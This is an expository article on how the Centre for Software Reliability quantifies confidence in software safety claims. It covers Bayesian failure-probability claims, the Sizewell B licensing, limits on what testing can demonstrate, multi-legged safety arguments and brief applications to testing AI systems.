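# Quantitative confidence in safety arguments at City University's Centre for Software Reliability

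## What does it mean to put a number on confidence in a safety claim?

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British standards and regulators require one for nuclear plant, air traffic equipment and military systems. When such a system runs on software, the evidence usually combines records of how the team developed the program, test results, mathematical analysis of the code, and the opinion of experienced engineers. This evidence very rarely makes anyone certain that the system is safe enough. Putting a number on confidence means giving a probability that the claim in the safety case is true.

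Much of the theory comes from the Centre for Software Reliability (CSR), founded in 1983 at City University London, now City St George's. Its early work helped establish probabilistic methods for failures caused by software, when reliability theory dealt mostly with hardware. Bev Littlewood, now an emeritus professor, wrote or co-wrote most of the relevant papers. City, University of London's *Staff* page lists Lorenzo Strigini as director and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield as professors of system and software dependability. Bloomfield also co-founded Adelard, a safety consultancy. David Wright and Andrey Povyakalo are regular co-authors.

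### Why a deterministic program has a probability of failure

Software does not wear out. It fails only because of faults, and a fault causes a failure every time its triggering circumstances recur exactly. Engineers call such failures systematic. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) recall in *Confidence* that some thirty years earlier, software experts argued that "reliability" was therefore a meaningless notion for programs.

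Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reply in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not what a user of the system will see. Nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which untried inputs would trigger a fault, since an engineer who knew that would fix it. For a reactor's safety system, the next input depends on the reactor's physical state at the moment of the emergency. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) adds that designers can also be wrong about which inputs are possible. The Ariane 5 rocket failed because software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was not designed to handle.

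Failures in use are uncertain, and probability is the usual way to express that uncertainty. For a system that acts only when something has gone wrong, the natural measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is called on to act. For a control system that works continuously, the measure is the failure rate per hour.

The pfd captures only one kind of uncertainty. Someone who knew that a system's pfd was exactly 1 in 1,000 still could not say which demand would be the bad one. This is aleatory uncertainty, uncertainty about when the system will fail. In practice nobody knows the pfd either, because tests are finite and the assumptions behind the analysis may be wrong. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about whether our assessment of the system is right. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism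 for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, think that software engineers have long neglected it. They treat the pfd as an unknown quantity P and let the assessor state a belief about it:

Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x

Here y is the claim, 1 − x is the confidence and x is the doubt. A claim such as "the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000" is incomplete without a level of confidence, such as 95%.

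Probability in this second role means a degree of belief, in the Bayesian sense, so it is personal to the assessor, which some engineers dislike. CSR researchers reply that expert judgement enters safety cases anyway, and that applying the same rules of probability to judgement and test data at least keeps the two consistent. The assessor can also learn from each new piece of evidence by using Bayes' theorem to update a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the evidence, to a posterior, the probabilities held afterwards.

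In an invented example, an assessor is 90% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is 1 in 10,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The system then handles 200 realistic demands without failing. The probability of that is 0.98 if the 1 in 10,000 figure is right and 0.13 if the 1 in 100 figure is right, so the assessor's confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure rises from 90% to about 98.5%.

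The same example shows what doubt costs. The assessor's probability that the very next demand fails is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by belief:

Prob(failure on a random demand) = ∫ p f(p) dp = E(P)

where f is the density that describes the assessor's beliefs. Before the tests this comes to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the pfd the assessor thinks most likely, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the 10% doubt.

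### Sizewell B

CSR's authors often return to the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The plant has a primary protection system that runs on software and a simpler, hard-wired secondary system that covers a narrower set of functions. The primary system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. According to Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, the nuclear inspectorate had judged in 1991 that software could merit a figure of that order if it comprehensively met a demanding "special case procedure", and that any shortfall would put the figure in question.

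According to Bishop and colleagues, experts in the nuclear industry looked at the quality of the production process, the tests and the analysis of the code, but could not agree that this evidence supported the figure of 1 in 10,000 with enough confidence. Outsiders also had doubts. The Independent reported that a professional society's task force had sent the inspectorate an open letter, which called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system.

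The solution was to require less reliability from the software. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 was enough for the primary system, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives typical figures of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, which multiply to give an overall target of 1 in 10 million. The justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware.

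The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, chiefly the production process and extensive static analysis, which examines code without running it. Littlewood and Strigini describe the analysis as probably the largest ever done with the tool Malpas. It found some problems, none of which threatened safety according to those involved, and parts of the program were too complex for the tool. Experts had to judge how much the analysis added to the safety case.

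Statistical testing, which uses simulated demands that mimic real ones in kind and frequency, was done only after the reactor was licensed. May, Hughes and Lunn published the work in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (1995). According to Bishop and colleagues, it supported the claim of 1 in 1,000 at a high level of confidence.

The claim was the same before and after those tests, which is a problem for the view that a safety case needs only a pfd. Littlewood and colleagues report that the assessors, including the regulator, already agreed that the software met 1 in 1,000, while others wanted statistical tests to make the same claim with greater confidence. There seemed to be "no objective basis (or principle)" for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

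Bishop and colleagues list what nobody could answer:

- How confident was the assessor in 1 in 1,000, and how confident did the regulator need to be to sign it off?
- How far did confidence in the original 1 in 10,000 fall short of what was needed?
- Does "sufficiently confident" mean that one may treat the number as true? If it means something like 99% sure, what happens to the other 1%?

At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that if one is fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000 is so cautious that it can go into the plant calculation as fact. (Bishop and colleagues later worked out, with a worst-case formula, when that step is legitimate.)

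### As confident as reasonably practicable

In March 1995 the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety set up a study group on computers in safety-critical roles, chaired by Littlewood. British safety law already had the principle that risk should be As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP), so the operator of a plant keeps reducing it until the cost becomes disproportionate to the gain. This principle is hard to apply to evidence, because a thousand tests without a failure give people better grounds for relying on a program but don't change the program or reduce its risk. In its 1998 report, the group therefore treated the amount of evidence as outside ALARP "as currently understood".

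During the discussions behind the published report, someone suggested a companion principle, that assessors should be As Confident As Reasonably Practicable (ACARP) that the required level has been reached. The report's recommendation is milder and does not use the phrase. It is that official guidance should recognise the level of confidence as part of what makes a safety case "adequate", and that somebody should define adequacy.

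The proposal had not been formally adopted by 2011, although the nuclear regulator's principles, reissued in 2006, already required independent "confidence-building" checks. ONR goes further in its current guide. It treats a failure probability as conservative if it is held with 95–99% confidence, and regards 1 in 10,000 as the lowest that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. It also expects operators to justify their confidence in a system and to explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable, which is effectively ACARP without the name. Statistical testing is also now scheduled earlier. For the protection system at Hinkley Point C, EDF proposed 50,000 tests on the final software release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*.

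### What doubt does to a safety rating

The case for ACARP depends on confidence affecting risk. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it does so directly, and they use safety integrity levels (SILs) to show it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for computer-based safety systems, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a system that acts on demand, SIL n means an average pfd between 10^−(n+1) and 10^−n. SIL 2 therefore runs from 0.001 to 0.01, and SIL 1, the worse band, from 0.01 to 0.1.

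Suppose an assessor thinks a pfd of 0.003 most likely, which is the middle of SIL 2 on a logarithmic scale. More doubt would widen a symmetrical curve of beliefs around that value without changing its average. Bloomfield and colleagues think symmetry implausible, because a pfd cannot be negative and so large uncertainty about a small number can spread only upwards. They use a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell shape, because reactor safety studies often do the same.

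With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm, the log-normal curve has

mode = exp(μ − σ²), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2), so mean / mode = exp(3σ²/2).

The mode of a log-normal curve is its most likely value. As the spread σ grows, the mean rises further above the mode, and is ten times as large when σ is about 1.2. With the mode fixed at 0.003, the mean reaches 0.01, the edge of SIL 1, when σ is about 0.9. The probability that the pfd lies below the mean is Φ(σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and for σ = 0.9 this is 67%. So when confidence in "SIL 2 or better" falls below about 67%, the mean pfd is in SIL 1, even though the assessor's best guess is still 0.003.

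| Spread σ | Most likely pfd | Mean pfd | Confidence in SIL 2 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 67% |
| 1.24 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 39% |

The first two rows correspond to curves that Bloomfield and colleagues plot; the third carries the same formulas further.

The 67% figure depends on holding the mode, the assessor's "best guess", fixed. If the best guess is instead the median, the value as likely to be too high as too low, the log-normal mean crosses into SIL 1 at about 78% confidence. They repeated some of the calculations with the gamma distribution, another lopsided curve, and report that the choice made little difference. Any curve with a long upper tail would show an effect in the same direction, but the exact threshold could change. Both thresholds are uncomfortably close to the 70% confidence that IEC 61508 accepts for some hardware failure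 data and operating history. The standard's part on software does not mention confidence at all.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked people. Twelve experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-rated systems, judged the pfd of one safety function in a published nuclear case study. They gave their judgements in four phases:

1. after a 20-minute presentation of the system;
2. after each expert had asked for further information and received privately whatever was available;
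3. after a presentation to everyone of all the information given out in that way;
4. after a Delphi phase, in which they could discuss their decisions with one another.

Three of the twelve experts were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it was in SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs gave a mean pfd of 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. The log-normal model would suggest a lower figure, since a curve with its peak at 0.003 and 90% of its weight inside SIL 2 has a mean of only about 0.005. The experts must have put some of their remaining 10% on pfds well above 0.01. A 10% belief that the pfd is around 0.1 adds 0.01 to the mean by itself.

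A study of this size can support very little. It covers one function of one system, and the experts had talked to each other before the last round. Nobody knew the true pfd, so there is no way to tell whether the confident majority or the doubters judged better. The headline result also leaves out a quarter of the sample, which would have made the average worse. Bloomfield and colleagues use the study only to show that a lopsided curve is plausible, and it seems adequate for that.

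Bloomfield and colleagues advise either claiming a lower SIL or collecting evidence against high failure rates. Assessors already tend to call a system SIL 1 when the evidence points to SIL 2 but leaves them uneasy, and the model justifies that habit. For arguments that rest on compliance with a development process, they suggest lowering the claim by two levels, though they have no data to support that figure. Failure-free operation is useful evidence against high failure rates because a system with a pfd of 0.1 is very unlikely to survive a hundred demands, while one with a pfd of 0.001 usually will. A system might enter service with a provisional, lower SIL and be given a higher one after running without failure, provided that the risk analysis allows for the more dangerous period at the start.

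## How much can testing show before a system goes into use?

A claim of 1 in 1,000 was enough for the protection software at Sizewell B, and engineers could eventually test for it. Other industries have far stricter requirements. American guidance for civil airliners calls for fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion hours of operation (10^−9 per hour), and a safety-critical processor for urban trains had a requirement of 10^−12 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) call such levels ultra-high in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that nobody can show, before a complex software system enters service, that it meets them.

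The aviation figure is reasonable for a large fleet, even though a billion hours is about 114,000 years. A thousand aircraft that fly about nine hours a day for 30 years accumulate roughly 100 million hours. Over that time, a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and each aircraft carries many such systems. In *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, Littlewood (2007) derives the figure from a requirement for the whole aircraft. If an aircraft may have one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours and contains about a hundred critical systems, the allowed failure rate for each system is 10^−9 per hour.

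### Debugging until the program is good enough

The obvious way to reach a demanding target is to run the program, fix each fault that shows up, and carry on. Reliability growth models take the times between successive failures and estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
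|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. These figures come from one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they saw the same pattern consistently. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so debugging removes them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the gain from removing a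 single fault that causes a failure every five years.

Growth models also tend to assume that repairs work. A bad repair can make a program worse by an unknown amount, and an assessor can't ignore that in a safety-critical system. A cautious assessor therefore gives credit mainly for the failure-free running time since the last fix.

### What a run without failures is worth

Littlewood and Strigini suppose that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The assessor's prior for λ is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem multiplies this density by e^(−λt₀). The result is another gamma distribution with b + t₀ in place of b. Averaging e^(−λt) over it gives

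P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The values of a and b depend on what the assessor already believes. To represent someone with no prior knowledge, statisticians often let both shrink towards zero, but when the test has produced no failures this doesn't yield a usable probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini instead treat every value of λ as equally likely beforehand, which amounts to a = 1 and b = 0:

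P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would take a billion hours of running without failure.

They concede that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore work out what an assessor must have believed before a test to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the system meets a required median time to failure of a million hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, which gives the system a 0.458 chance of running a million hours without failure before the test begins. The thousand hours of testing raise that chance to 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b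 = 332,333, the chance before testing is 0.499.

The core of the result doesn't depend on the gamma distribution. A system can last a million hours beyond the test only if it first passes the test. So for a system that has passed to have a 50% chance of lasting another million hours, its prior chance of surviving the whole period must be half its prior chance of passing. In the first example, the assessor gave the system a 92% chance of passing, so the prior for the whole period had to be 46%. A pessimist who gave it only a 20% chance of passing would need a prior of just 10%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore slightly overstate the point when they say that one must already believe in a million-hour system. But even the pessimist must give the system a 10% chance of surviving a period a thousand times longer than the test, and that belief needs evidence from a source other than the test.

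For a system that acts on demand, the calculation uses the number of demands in place of hours. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior, so that every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after n demands without failure

P(pfd ≤ y) = 1 − (1 − y)^(n+1)

For a pfd of 1 in 1,000, confidence first reaches 99% at n = 4,602, the number of demands that Bishop and colleagues use as their standard illustration. Littlewood notes that the same tests also support a pfd of 0.0005 at 90% confidence and 0.00015 at 50%, and that any claim has some level of confidence behind it. He asks whether his audience would board an aircraft whose regulator was 0.1% confident that the flight control software met 10^−9.

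The number of failure-free demands or hours needed for 99% confidence is about 4.6 divided by the claimed bound on failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 46,000 demands, close to the 50,000 tests proposed for Hinkley Point C. The aviation requirement needs 4.6 billion hours.

All of these figures assume that the tests follow the operational profile, the pattern of inputs the system meets in real use, and that the oracle, the method of deciding whether each output was correct, never makes a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, think these assumptions now matter more than they did. Fast, cheap computers can simulate far more demands than anyone could run in 1993, so the number of tests is less often the obstacle, and the doubt is now about the test equipment and the oracle. If there is a 2% chance that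 the test rig would report success whatever the software did, a million passes are no better than a thousand at ruling that out.

### The same conclusion from NASA

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center used classical statistics to reach the same conclusion about testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. A failure probability of 10^−9 for a ten-hour flight implies a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing one copy of the system until it failed would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also fitted a growth model to data from an experimental program that received ten inputs a second. Under this model, 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the target, and the last of these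 would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They found one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service, because the test time depends on the number of those inputs. A system that gets one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test each one, could reach the target in about 16 months. They doubted that this would help much, since slow systems usually do more work per input and someone must still check every answer. The exception helps explain why statistical testing suits reactor protection, where real demands are rare, much better than flight control.

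Butler and Finelli criticised the widespread view that software validation must be statistical. They saw a choice between lowering the requirements and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini instead wanted to keep using probabilities and change what people require of the software.

### Why other evidence does not close the gap

If tests are too weak, the strong prior belief has to come from other evidence. One candidate is the record of the development method. Suppose that a method has produced n systems and that all of them turned out to be ultra-reliable. If every project has the same unknown chance of success, and the assessor starts with no view about that chance, the probability that the next one succeeds is

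(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes out of ten give a probability of 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. The real position is worse, because most methods have little measured evidence of success and nobody knows how to measure how similar two software projects are. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system.

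Another candidate is redundancy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a vote on their outputs. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the voted system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

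Programmers make similar mistakes, but even if they didn't, versions would still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. In an invented example, 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version therefore has a pfd of 1 in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million demands. The true figure is 1 in 10,000, because both versions receive the hard inputs at the same time.

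Measuring the dependence directly brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, which could mislead testers into concluding that the versions were independent and the system hundreds of times safer than it is.

Mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for statistics, because people and tools make errors in proofs. An assessor who learns that a proof is wrong still doesn't know whether the program fails often or almost never. Better tools can reduce these errors, but they can't remove the gap between the formal description that a proof is about and the machine in its real surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, though in 1993 they knew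 of no such problem. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Gradually improving a trusted design works well for many mechanical products. But there is evidence that the reliability of large programs eventually levels off, when the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

Combining evidence does help. A good record for the development method gives a better prior than ignorance, and a long run without failure then improves on it. The two together still fall well short, because the record justifies only a modest prior and the test adds only a modest amount to it. (CSR researchers later built formal models of such combinations.)

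### Objections to measuring at all

Some practitioners accept the limit and conclude that the numbers are useless. According to Littlewood and Strigini, these practitioners believe that nobody can quantify design faults, and that asking for a figure wastes money and invites self-deception. They would rather improve engineering practice without calculating a figure. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who recommends one set of practices over another is predicting fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability even without a number. If the calculation shows weak grounds for confidence in a flight control system, they consider that useful.

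Others have used the same limit to defend existing certification. The aviation industry's software guidance, DO-178, prescribes development and checking activities but sets no failure rate for software, on the grounds that estimation methods aren't trustworthy enough. They argue that if nobody can demonstrate 10^−9, DO-178 is right not to require it. This thinking is common outside aviation too. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), for example, calls increasingly rigorous technique "the established solution" for software.

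Littlewood and Strigini answer that being unable to show a property is no evidence that the system has it. If the 10^−9 requirement comes from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it must cover every cause of failure, including design faults. They would rather design the aircraft or plant so that its software doesn't have to meet such a figure, by using separate safety mechanisms and keeping critical functions simple and isolated. Otherwise, regulators can openly accept a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about risk.

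Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, criticize the model itself. The calculation based on demands treats each demand as a trial in a Bernoulli process, in which trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that runs perfectly 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours before failing on the next leap day. They argue that such examples show the model is "fundamentally flawed" for most software, although it might suit a simple interlock with no memory.

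Peter Ladkin, a safety consultant, replied in the same journal with *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). He says that an assessor must first define a trial, including its starting state, and have reason to think that trials don't affect one another. A counter that carries over from run to run breaks that condition, and resetting the memory before each trial restores it. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and the test never sampled the date that matters. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call this a textbook mistake in using the method. They add that engineers in the nuclear industry widely accept the model for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands, and that more general models exist for other cases.

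These replies are correct about the mathematics. Even taken at face value, 35,040 hours without failure supports a claim of only about one failure in 7,600 hours at 99% confidence, far short of showing that the program is correct. But Daniels and Tudor are still right that it is hard to identify everything in the environment that a program depends on. An assessor who doesn't know that the date matters won't think to sample it. Ladkin agrees that nobody should use the test lengths tabulated in IEC 61508 without checking that the model fits.

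Daniels and Tudor also appeal to experience. About 27,000 commercial jets are in service, and they know of no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini find this record extraordinarily impressive, but note that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical. To use it for a new aircraft, one would have to show that most earlier systems really achieved 10^−9 and that following the standard was the reason, and then estimate the chance of another success. Good service records also come too late to inform the decision to certify.

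The record is also narrower than it sounds. Daniels and Tudor say that in both Boeing 737 MAX accidents the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. They recommend better requirements and formal methods, backed by testing. Statistical testing also misses unsafe requirements if the oracle only compares the output with the specification.

### Is there a fixed limit?

Littlewood and Strigini say their 1993 paper set no general limit on the probability of failure on demand that an assessor can justify, although many readers took it to rule out anything better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The paper does mention 1 in 10,000, but as British nuclear guidance on software. The figure an assessor can justify depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Littlewood and Strigini think it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a protection program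 a few lines long and an air traffic control network.

In 2011 they stood by the paper's main conclusion and said they would put more weight on confidence in claims if they rewrote it. Requirements had become stricter by then. The protection system of the EPR reactor proposed for Britain had a required probability of failure on demand of 10^−9, a hundred times more demanding than the 10^−7 required of Sizewell B's protection system.

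Recent work on AI systems applies these ideas without disputing the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that only statistical analysis can establish how well such a system works, because engineers can't find and repair the fault when a neural network goes wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, not reliability.

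Zhao shows what a usable claim about a language model might look like. A customer-support service would pass if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of its conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. That target is modest, and 119 independent conversations without a serious failure would meet it, but the assumptions are difficult. Conversations can share users, stored context and the state of the service, so 2,000 responses may carry much less information than 2,000 independent trials. The human or AI judges who act as the oracle also make mistakes. Estimated reliability also depends heavily on the operational profile, which is the assumed mix of tasks. GPT-4o, for example, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another.

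*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper bound on the chance that the next session reveals a kind of failure developers don't already know about. Developers can check the bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough. The basic version needs sessions drawn independently from real use and a reliable way to recognise both failures and new kinds of failure. Extensions allow the mix of tasks to differ from real use in known ways and let a cheap AI judge do some of the labelling. As with other failure-free testing, if n sessions produce no failures, a valid 99% bound cannot fall much below 4.6/n, so a thousand failure-free sessions can at best put the chance of a new kind of failure below about 1 in 200.

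## Does a second, different line of argument raise confidence?

Testing alone supports only modest claims. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) found that even flawless service by similar earlier products raises confidence in a new one only a little. Many safety cases therefore use a multi-legged argument, in which two or more self-contained lines of evidence and reasoning (legs) support the same claim. At Sizewell B, one leg covered the quality of the development process and the other the finished product. Def Stan 00-55, a British defence standard, suggested one leg based on proof and one on statistical testing.

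The idea comes from engineering, where a backup of a different design protects against faults in the main system. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) noted that there was no theory of how much confidence a second argument leg adds, and made a first attempt at one.

They separate two sources of doubt. The evidence may be too weak, or the assumptions behind it may be false. Let α be the doubt that remains when the evidence is favourable and the assumptions hold, and let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, then

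doubt ≤ α(1 − p) + p

With α and p both at 0.1, doubt is 0.19 and confidence is 81%. More testing reduces α but cannot bring this bound on doubt below p, whereas a second leg with different assumptions can. Suppose both legs use statistical tests, r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, and two sound legs get no more credit than one. The bound is then α(1 − r) + r, which gives a confidence of 85.5% if r is 0.05 and 89.1% if r is 0.01. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%.

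A proof leg helps more, because a proof with true assumptions proves the claim true. The tests alone give 81% confidence, and a proof whose assumptions have a 10% chance of being false gives 90%. If those assumptions fail independently of the ones behind the tests, the combined doubt is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019, so confidence rises to 98.1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect such independence in practice. Someone who discovers that the tests misrepresented real use may well wonder whether the same engineers also wrote the wrong specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood also point out that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of physical constants for more than a century, even though they check each other's measurements.

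### How a wrong specification links the legs

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a testing leg and a verification leg in more detail. They used a Bayesian belief network (BBN), a graph of uncertain quantities with probability tables that show how each depends on others. It has six nodes:

- the system's true pfd;
- whether the specification is correct;
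- whether the test oracle is correct;
- the test result;
- the result of verifying the program against the specification;
- whether the assessor accepts the claim.

The specification influences the pfd, the oracle and the verification result. If it leaves out a dangerous condition, programmers may build a system that mishandles that condition, and verification will still confirm that the program matches the specification. Testers who based their oracle on the same document will mark the wrong output as right. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong, and passes its tests if the oracle is wrong.

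In the simplest example, the assessor is 80% sure that the specification is correct. A system has a 50% chance of being perfect if the specification is correct and a 20% chance if it is wrong. An imperfect system has a 36.8% chance of having a probability of failure on demand (pfd) above 1 in 1,000, and it never passes verification when the specification is correct. The system passes verification and then 4,602 test demands, the number that would give 99% confidence in a pfd no higher than 1 in 1,000 in the simple testing model.

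A bad system can get through only if the specification is wrong, so the result depends on how the oracle behaves in that case:

- If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests catch nearly all the bad systems and the final doubt is 0.00022.
- If the oracle is always wrong as well, the tests are worthless. Bad systems that pass have a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.368 = 0.059, and all systems that pass have a probability of 0.6, so doubt is 0.059/0.6 = 0.098. Verification alone would leave the same doubt.

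In another example, verification can make mistakes, the specification has a 65% chance of being correct, and the oracle has a 50% chance. Verification and testing each leave a doubt of 0.12 on their own, and together they leave 0.045. Multiplying the single-leg doubts as if the legs were independent would give 0.014, which is far too low. The assessor was about 80% confident before seeing any evidence, and multiplying counts that initial belief twice.

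Even the fall to 0.045 probably overstates how much the second leg helps. Littlewood and Wright describe the correctness of the specification and the oracle as positively related here, but the probabilities they print show the opposite. The oracle has a 71% chance of being right when the specification is wrong and only a 38% chance when the specification is right. Reversing the relationship and keeping everything else the same gives a doubt of about 0.09. In another of their examples, the errors do tend to occur together. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074 and the two together leave 0.062, so adding verification to testing removes only about a sixth of the remaining doubt.

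### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can even make an assessor less confident. In one example, an assessor is 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, but after seeing 17,921 test demands without a failure, is only 66.8% confident. This assessor thought the pfd was probably about 0.0004 and so expected about seven failures. Seeing none suggests that the oracle is missing them, and the probability of a faulty oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. If the oracle is faulty, the specification is more likely to be faulty too, and so the system is more likely to be bad.

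Littlewood and Wright then looked for a case in which each leg raises confidence by itself but adding one to the other lowers it. They found this one:

| Evidence | Confidence in a pfd below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without failure | 99.9627% |
| Both | 96.71% |

An assessor who has seen the test results loses confidence on learning that the system also passed verification. This assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks even then only about 1% of systems are perfect. A system therefore has less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, while every system passes against a wrong one. Because a pass is over a hundred times more likely if the specification is wrong, it raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.03% to 3.9%. The tests lower that probability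 only to 3.7%, because a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle.

Littlewood and Wright doubt that these beliefs are realistic. Few experts would be 99.97% sure that a specification is correct, and the cautious assumption that every check against a wrong specification passes may exaggerate the effect. They take no position on whether the effect would occur when real experts judge real systems.

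They found no case in which adding successful tests to a verification leg that raises confidence lowers it, and they suspect that their model rules it out. For a claim that the system is perfect, they can prove it. A perfect system always passes its tests, so by Bayes' theorem

P(perfect | no failures) = P(perfect) / P(no failures) ≥ P(perfect)

and the same argument works after a successful verification.

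Even this simplified network has twelve adjustable parameters, and its behaviour surprised the people who built it. BBN users usually enter one set of numbers and have software calculate one answer, which would not reveal any of these effects. Littlewood and Wright call their results "a strong warning against a naive trust" in that practice.

### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

Redundant systems don't have this problem. If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, the pair is at least as likely to do so as the better channel alone, because adding a backup doesn't change the main channel. New evidence, however, can change how an assessor interprets the old evidence.

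The hard part is working out how much a backup helps, since both channels may fail on the same difficult demands. For two fallible channels, A and B, the probability that both fail is

pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA and θB are the chances that a program developed for channel A or channel B, respectively, would fail on a given demand. The covariance measures how much the demands that are hard for one channel also tend to be hard for the other, but assessors can rarely estimate it.

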